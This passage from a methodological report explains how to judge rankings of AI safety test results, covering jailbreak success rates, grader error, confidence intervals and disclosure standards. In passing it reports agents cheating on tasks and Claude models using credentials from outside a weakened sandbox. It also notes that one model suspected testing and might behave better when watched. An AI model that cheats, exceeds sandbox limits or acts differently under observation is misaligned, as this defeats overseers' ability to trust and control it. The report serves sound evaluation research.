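The direction of a very large gap can also be reliable despite systematic error. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a hundredfold gap between the safeguards of leading models. If the higher figure were three times too high and the lower figure three times too low, the true gap would still be about elevenfold. That would be enough to say which of the two models has stronger safeguards, but not to rank the models between them.

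Beyer and colleagues also mention that 100 carefully selected questions can approximate a model's result on MMLU, an exam benchmark with more than 15,000 questions, so not every test must be large. However, MMLU is a fixed list, so researchers can check the small set's results against the full set's. Red teaming has no complete list of attacks to check against, and new attacks keep appearing.

The premise that the order depends on the set-up has stronger evidence on both sides. Defenders of ranking reply that absolute scores may change from one test to another while the order stays the same. Beyer and colleagues cite research by Salaudeen and Hardt, who found that improvements in model design developed on one dataset often carry over to different data. There is some support for this in safety testing too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results from an AI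 security company, includes these scores for three recent models, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order each time. If the three orders were random and independent, they would all match once in 36 cases. But the chemical and biological tests both measure resistance to jailbreaks, so they are probably not independent. The two OpenAI models also score close together every time. The scores support placing Neon behind the other two on these tests better than they support the order of Astra and Sol.

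Results from separate tests of cheating agree less well. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in which Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, and a Grok model had 78%. In Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Opus cheated less than Grok in both tests, but the size of the difference varied. The gap was 67 percentage points in CheatBench and 47 in Gray Swan's test, while Grok's rate was about 7 times Opus's in CheatBench and about 12 times in Gray Swan's test.

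The rest of the order seems to change more. OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's cheating test. In CheatBench, the model after Opus 5.5 was Muse Spark 1.3, with 39%. IT Brew describes CheatBench as covering the major models, so OpenAI's models presumably scored at least 39% and did not come first. CheatBench may have tested older versions, and the two tests probably define cheating differently. But a buyer who saw only one test would get a very different impression of OpenAI's models depending on which test it was.

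Hoang's chess experiment shows how a definition could have this effect. A model that assumed from the start that "your ability" excluded chess programs would have looked far more honest than Astra under the original wording, but about equally honest under the clearer wording. The gap under the original wording would then mostly come from differences in how the models interpreted an ambiguous instruction.

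The premise that safety has no single scale is harder to answer. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 tries in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases, respectively. Google's models were not near the top in the cheating test. Anyone who combines the two results into one ranking has to decide how much each matters, and different weights can produce different winners.

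Beyer and colleagues point out that developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. They recommend testing only content that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a ranking doesn't penalise a model for something its developer chose to allow. They also want tests of defences to report how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would come first in any ranking by attack success rate.

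Allowing more tries can also remove the differences that a ranking depends on. In the 2025 contest, each model faced about 80,000 attacks on average, so chance had little effect on the overall rates. The organisers then tested models on a selected set of attacks. With a single try, success rates ranged from 20% to 60%, but The Decoder reports that nearly every attack succeeded within ten tries, which would leave little difference between the models to rank.

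A practical reply to the last premise, that readers will read too much into the order, is that they have to choose anyway. A company has to buy some model, and a regulator has to decide which models to examine first. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that anyone who hosts an open model needs to know whether it behaves reasonably by default. He also hopes that public comparisons will start a "race to the top" on safety. Without independent comparisons, buyers would depend mostly on what developers publish about their own models.

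This is a good argument for publishing the results, but it doesn't require a ranking. If A, B and C cost the same and work equally well, a buyer should choose C because it has the best chance of being the safest, even though that chance is only 67%. If C costs twice as much, the buyer needs to know how much safer it is, which a rank can't show. The interval from −4 to 18 points can, and it gives the buyer little reason to pay much more for C than for A.

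Regulators also need more than a ranking. A rule that excluded the lowest-ranked of ten models would exclude one even if all ten were equally safe, and would pass the best one even if all ten were dangerous. A maximum attack success rate avoids this, but it depends on the absolute rate, the figure that grader error and attack settings change most easily.

### Gray Swan's cheating scores

Gray Swan's cheating test illustrates how far one set of results can support a ranking or only a direction. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks without being attacked, but it has the same statistical problems as red-team comparisons. Each of the 20 models is scored by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario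 ran five times. At least some scenarios must have had several variants, because 25 scenarios with five runs each could produce only multiples of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%.

The scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even if repeated runs added no information, leaving only 25 independent results per model, Gemini's margin of error would be about 19 points either way, far less than the 62-point gap. Grader error would also have to be very large to explain the gap. For example, if both models really cheated in about 32% of runs, the grader would have to wrongly flag another 31% of Gemini's runs and miss cheating in 31% of Astra's. The results therefore strongly support the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than GPT-6.2 Astra in this test.

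Models with neighbouring scores are much harder to separate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, roughly as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. If Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is also based on the equivalent of 140 independent runs, the interval for the gap between them is −1.7 to 9.5 points, and the probability that Neon cheats more is about 91%. This is reasonable evidence for the direction of the difference, but it could be considerably weaker if the grader mistakenly flagged slightly more honest runs for Neon than for Opus.

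At the bottom of the table, the interval for the 11.9-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would barely exclude zero on the same assumption. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so some gaps of borderline significance should appear by chance. At the top, Astra and Sol differ by 0.3 points. A grader that wrongly flagged one honest run in 100 would add about one point to either score, which is more than Astra's entire rate.

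Dividing the models into groups avoids some of these problems, but the boundaries between groups need the same evidence as ranks. Faisal reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest scores, which suggests a group, but Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, worse than Gemini 4 Neon. These scores therefore compare particular models and don't establish a ranking of companies.

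### Anthropic's sandbox results

In November 2026, Anthropic published results for three of its own models in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to confine an agent) that it had deliberately weakened. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

If the rates of 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 are simple shares of the same number of scenarios, there must have been at least 359 scenarios, because no smaller number gives two whole counts that round to those percentages. With 359 scenarios, the counts would be 11 for Mythos 5.2 and 12 for Opus 5.5, and the probability that Mythos 5.2 truly has the lower rate would be only about 58%. Anthropic would need about 120,000 separate scenarios per model to reliably detect a true gap of 0.2 percentage points.

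The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is about 36 points, and the margin of error for a test of that size is about 5 points. Chance can't explain the gap, and grader error could explain it only if the grader missed most of Mythos 5.2's violations or if most of the violations it flagged for Mythos 5 were false. The results therefore support a clear direction between Mythos 5 and each of the two newer models, but they don't support a ranking of those two.

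This direction is less certain to hold in real use. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its 3.1% could be accurate for the sandbox but too low for ordinary work.

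## How to report a directional result

Suppose two people read all 300 answers from models A, B and C, and their labels confirm the grader's totals of 22, 18 and 15 successes. Many testers would publish a league table:

| Rank | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 15% |
| 2 | B | 18% |
| 3 | A | 22% |

A directional report would use two tables, one for the models and one for the gaps between them:

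| Model | Successful attacks | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18 of 100 | 18% | 12% to 27% |
| C | 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| A | 22 of 100 | 22% | 15% to 31% |

| Pair | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Probability that the first model is more vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 7 | −4 to 18 | 90% |
| A and B | 4 | −7 to 15 | 76% |
| B and C | 3 | −7 to 13 | 72% |

The new tables have no rank column. The models appear in random order because alphabetical order would happen to repeat the ranking. Below the tables, the report would give one sentence for each claim that the data support:

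- In one run, with a single try at each of 100 base requests, 22 attacks succeeded against A, 18 against B and 15 against C.
- A is probably more vulnerable than C to attacks of this kind, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.
- The evidence about B is too weak to place it above or below either of the other models.
- In the example category, three of ten attacks succeeded against A and one of ten against C, which is too few to say which model is weaker there.

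The report should add that the intervals and probabilities leave out variation between runs, which could make "probably" a generous description.

Without the human check, the tester would have to drop the second sentence and state in the first only that the grader marked more attacks on A as successful.

### Wording that claims too much or too little

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "C is the safest of the three models." | C has only a 67% chance of being the least vulnerable, and only to this kind of attack. |
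| "A is 47% more vulnerable than C." | A's true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.7 times C's. |
| "The differences are not significant, so the models are equally safe." | The results are compatible with an 18-point gap between A and C. |
| "These results are directional and call for caution." | The reader learns neither which models differ nor how likely the difference is. |
| "No test can prove that a model is safe." | This is true of every test, so it gives no information about this one. |

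The third example looks cautious but claims too much. At rates like these, a tester would need at least 450 separate attacks per model to show that A and C differ by less than 5 points, even if the two scores were equal.

Some reports put a caveat such as "small samples, not a ranking" above a table sorted by score. Most readers will look at the top row and remember the winner, so a tester who believes the caveat should not sort the table that way. Sorting by score is reasonable when the gaps are large compared with all the errors, or when a reader needs to look up one model among dozens, though alphabetical order works just as well for lookup.

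### What to disclose

A reader can check a directional claim only if the report describes how the tester produced the numbers. Each of these items exposes a particular error:

| Item | Error that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the attacker, target and grader models | A change in the test that looks like a change in safety |
| Tries per base request and the stopping rule | A one-shot rate next to an any-of-$K$ rate |
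| Number of complete runs, with the score from each | A conclusion that depends on one lucky run |
| Number of distinct base requests in each cell | Rewordings of one request that pass for independent attacks |
| Full grading instructions, including any cutoff | Different definitions of success |
| Count of every grade for every model | Partial successes in the total, or a grader that never uses one of its labels |
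| Grader's error rates on each model according to human labels | A gap that comes from the grader |
| Exclusions for each model, with reasons | Attacks missing from one model's results |

Exclusions are easy to overlook. If the attacker model refused to carry out 20 of the 100 attacks on C, the 15 successes would be 15% of the planned attacks but 19% of the completed ones. Using the second figure would cut the gap between A and C from 7 points to about 3. Testers sometimes have good reason to exclude answers. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that Yangsibo Huang's group filtered out some answers that contained no real text because its grader had wrongly marked them as harmful. A reader still needs to know how many answers such a filter removed for each model.

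The reported settings should include the maximum answer length, because two testers with different limits could get different scores from the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research by Mantas Mazeika's group in which the measured ASR fell as the target models' answers got longer. They suggest that the grader's error rates may vary with answer length.

Full disclosure can conflict with safety, because successful attacks and harmful answers may help real attackers. Bin Safi therefore published the labels, individual votes, grading instructions and analysis code but restricted access to the answers. Outsiders can recalculate every rate from the published files, although they can't check the labels without access to the answers.

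### Two sets of recommendations

Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures as a minimum for any published jailbreak rate:

1. the grader's exact name and size, the number of verdicts per answer and the voting rule;
2. the number of answers that each grader put in each class;
3. the exact grading instructions, and how far any revision changed the score;
4. the rules for answers that neither refuse nor provide harmful content;
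5. the temperatures of the target and grader, and how often the grader disagrees with itself;
6. the source of the harmful requests and the rule for selecting them;
7. the size and design of any human check, or a statement that there was none;
8. both the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate.

Bin Safi's own results show why several of these matter. On 100 attacks that encoded or disguised the request, the reference grader classed 99 answers as non-refusals but none as compliant. Across all eight graders, the number of non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100 because the instructions had no class for garbled attempts to decode the request. A paper that counted every non-refusal as a success could have reported almost any success rate above 49% for these attacks.

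The non-refusal rate also varied with the source of the requests. With the same target and grader, it was 58% for requests from one public list and 43% for requests from another. After Bin Safi adjusted for the mix of harm types, the gap shrank to 11 points and its interval included zero, so part of the gap came from the mix and the rest may be chance.

Inconsistent grading matters most for the answers counted as successes in an ASR. Among answers that the reference grader marked as compliance by majority vote, its three verdicts differed on 18% in one set and 14% in another. At those rates, three or four of the 22 successes against A would have had a split vote.

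Comparing class counts takes no extra work and can reveal a very bad grader, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which marked none of Gemma's answers as compliance. Bin Safi turned this comparison into a rule that flags a grader if it uses a label no more than a third as often as other competent graders do. The rule applies only if another grader gives that label to at least 10% of the answers. In a fourth set of answers, no grader reached 10% for compliance, so the rule didn't apply, even though Llama identified only 2 of the reference grader's 41 successes. The check can therefore miss a failing grader when the target model is well defended, which is when false reassurance is most likely.

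Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define precisely what they are measuring, for example with a probabilistic threat model, and choose estimands that are comparable and would support the intended claim. They also recommend checking that answering each base request would count as a violation. Testers should report the grader's performance separately for each target model and, where relevant, each attack method, and correct the scores if the errors differ substantially.

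These recommendations apply mostly before the test, while Bin Safi's list applies mostly to the finished report. A tester who has collected no human labels can satisfy Bin Safi by saying so, but can't report the grader's performance on each model, which Chouldechova's group asks for. However, the group doesn't specifically ask for class counts or the effect of revising the instructions.

Neither set is enough for a directional report. Bin Safi's list omits the number of tries per base request, possibly because Bin Safi's experiment used one answer to each fixed prompt. A report could therefore meet all eight items while giving one model ten tries and another 50. Following the second recommendation from Chouldechova's group would reveal that difference, but the group's main concern is bias, and neither set requires several runs or a confidence interval.

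The checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting confidence intervals and stating which kinds of randomness they cover, such as the choice of test items, the human labels or repeated grading. It also advises evaluators to weaken their claims when a grader looks unreliable, instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

Testers need to plan these disclosures before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. They had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail needed for a reanalysis. A log that stores every attack, answer and verdict, along with the run and try number, would let others calculate a different rate later.

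### Official guidance

Official guidance has so far dealt mostly with ordinary benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft standard for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In November 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* opened comment on a further draft about uplift, or how much an AI system helps people do things they could not otherwise do.

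Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft notes that scores vary with both the model's sampling and the choice of test items, and warns that the analysis may miss other sources of variation, such as prompt format.

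The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in their tests and recommend reporting how much each task's results vary. An agent that always fails the same tasks needs a different remedy from one that fails different tasks each time, even if their averages are equal. A red-team tester could use the same information to estimate how quickly a model's any-of-$K$ rate will rise as $K$ increases.

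The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) represents ten members, including the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States. It covers automated tests but explicitly excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, the two subjects that matter most here. Its advice to compare automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias, still applies.

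The guidance also says that evaluators should use the same criteria and graders for every model, so that differences in scores reflect the answers rather than the grading. For red teaming, this advice is incomplete unless a person also checks the grader's judgments on each model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding in principle. According to the Network's document, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (the results hold under real-world conditions) and reproducibility. Outsiders would have little chance of reproducing a league table published without its grading instructions or number of tries.

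### What published comparisons disclose

Recent comparisons vary in how much a reader can check. The Llama Scout paper included its outcome counts, so readers could see that they did not match its headline rate. Reporting only the percentage would have hidden the mismatch and made the paper less useful.

Published accounts of Gray Swan's cheating test give the number of scenarios, the number of repeats and a confidence interval for at least one model. To judge the many small gaps between models with neighbouring scores, a reader would also need the grader's error rates on each model. For Anthropic's sandbox test, the percentages alone are enough to work out a minimum number of scenarios, but not the actual number. Printing the counts next to the percentages would easily solve this.

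FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The data company Scale AI developed it with a centre at NIST and tested about 30 models. The models generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. If the questions are independent, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so models with similar scores could easily be ranked in the wrong order. A ranking by accuracy would also be ambiguous, because the most accurate model is the most useful to an honest chemist and potentially to a dangerous one.

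Scale AI kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them, but this makes outside checks harder. Junjie Chu's group published its requests, and without them Chouldechova and colleagues could not have discovered that many of the supposedly harmful ones were harmless. A tester who keeps requests private could let independent reviewers read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish the reviewers' count of clear, borderline and invalid requests.

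### Spending a limited budget

Adding attacks is often not the most useful way to improve a comparison, even though it is usually the cheapest. If nobody has checked the grader on every model, human labels should come first, because a larger test would reduce random error but not the grader's bias. At three minutes per answer, one person could label all 300 answers from A, B and C in 15 hours.

In a larger test, people can label only a sample, and the variance formula from Lee and colleagues shows whether the attacks or the labels contribute more uncertainty. With the grader that catches 55% of model C's successes, a test with 100 attacks and 50 labelled answers of each kind gets about 61% of its variance from the attacks and 39% from the labels. With 1,000 attacks and the same labels, 86% comes from the labels, so the tester should collect more labels before adding attacks.

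Lee and colleagues also show that labelling equal numbers of successes and failures is not always best. Their procedure labels a small pilot sample, such as ten of each, and uses the grader's error rates to decide how to divide the rest. For model A, the best division is about three failures per success. A random sample of its answers would contain about four per success, which is close enough that a tester can skip the pilot. Prediction-powered inference also requires a random sample.

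Once the grader's errors are controlled, the next thing to check is how many distinct base requests the test contains. In the earlier example, A's 100 attacks were ten rewordings of each of ten requests, and they gave about as much information as 18 independent attacks. Doubling the number of rewordings per request would raise that figure only to 19, while doubling the number of requests would raise it to 36. Either change would bring the total to 200 attacks.

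Adding runs matters most when the attacker model adapts or learns during a run, because chance results early in the run may affect all the attacks in it. A few runs won't measure the variation between runs well. If three runs against A gave 17, 22 and 28 successes, chance within the runs alone would produce a spread at least that large about 17% of the time. Instead of trying to estimate the variation precisely, the tester can divide the new attacks among several independent runs and use new base requests in each. This reduces both the error from variation between runs and the error from the choice of requests. Every model should get the same new requests to keep the benefit of pairing.

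Sometimes the largest uncertainty is about what counts as success. If two careful graders disagree about a fifth of the answers, it is better to spend money on clearer grading instructions and a second round of labelling than on new data.

### Conditions for a stronger claim

Before collecting more data, the tester should write down what would justify removing the word "probably" from the claim about A and C. A reasonable standard would require all of these results:

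- In several new runs with new base requests, the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely above zero, using only the new data.
- A second grader, unrelated to either model or to the first grader, also finds a higher rate for A.
- Human labels on a random sample from each model give a corrected gap whose interval lies entirely above zero.

A second test in which A merely scores higher doesn't meet the first condition, because that would happen almost half the time even if the models were equally vulnerable. If the true gap is 7 points, the second test needs about 480 separate attacks per model, or 200 shared ones, as estimated earlier.

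The tester should also fix the number of new attacks in advance. Checking the result after every 100 attacks and stopping as soon as the gap is significant raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14% over five checks.

Agreement between two graders is helpful but can't replace the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, both graders scored the less accurate model clearly higher. In mathematics, where the models were practically equal, the two graders gave Qwen statistically significant leads of 4.6 and 3.8 points. Those leads are similar in size to the gaps between B and its neighbours. A second grader is more useful when it disagrees with the first, because the tester then knows that the direction depends on the choice of grader.

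Even if A meets all three conditions, the claim applies only to this attacker model and this number of tries. To say that A is more vulnerable to automated attacks in general, the tester would need to repeat the comparison with different attacker models and at several values of $K$. A full ranking would require the same evidence for every pair of adjacent models. If the true rates of B and C are 18% and 15%, telling just those two apart would take about 2,400 separate attacks on each.

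The plan should also say what the tester will do if the new test fails to meet the standard. If the new interval includes zero, the tester should publish the results of both tests and keep or weaken the original wording. Publishing only the result with the larger gap would bring back the exaggeration that the new data were meant to remove.
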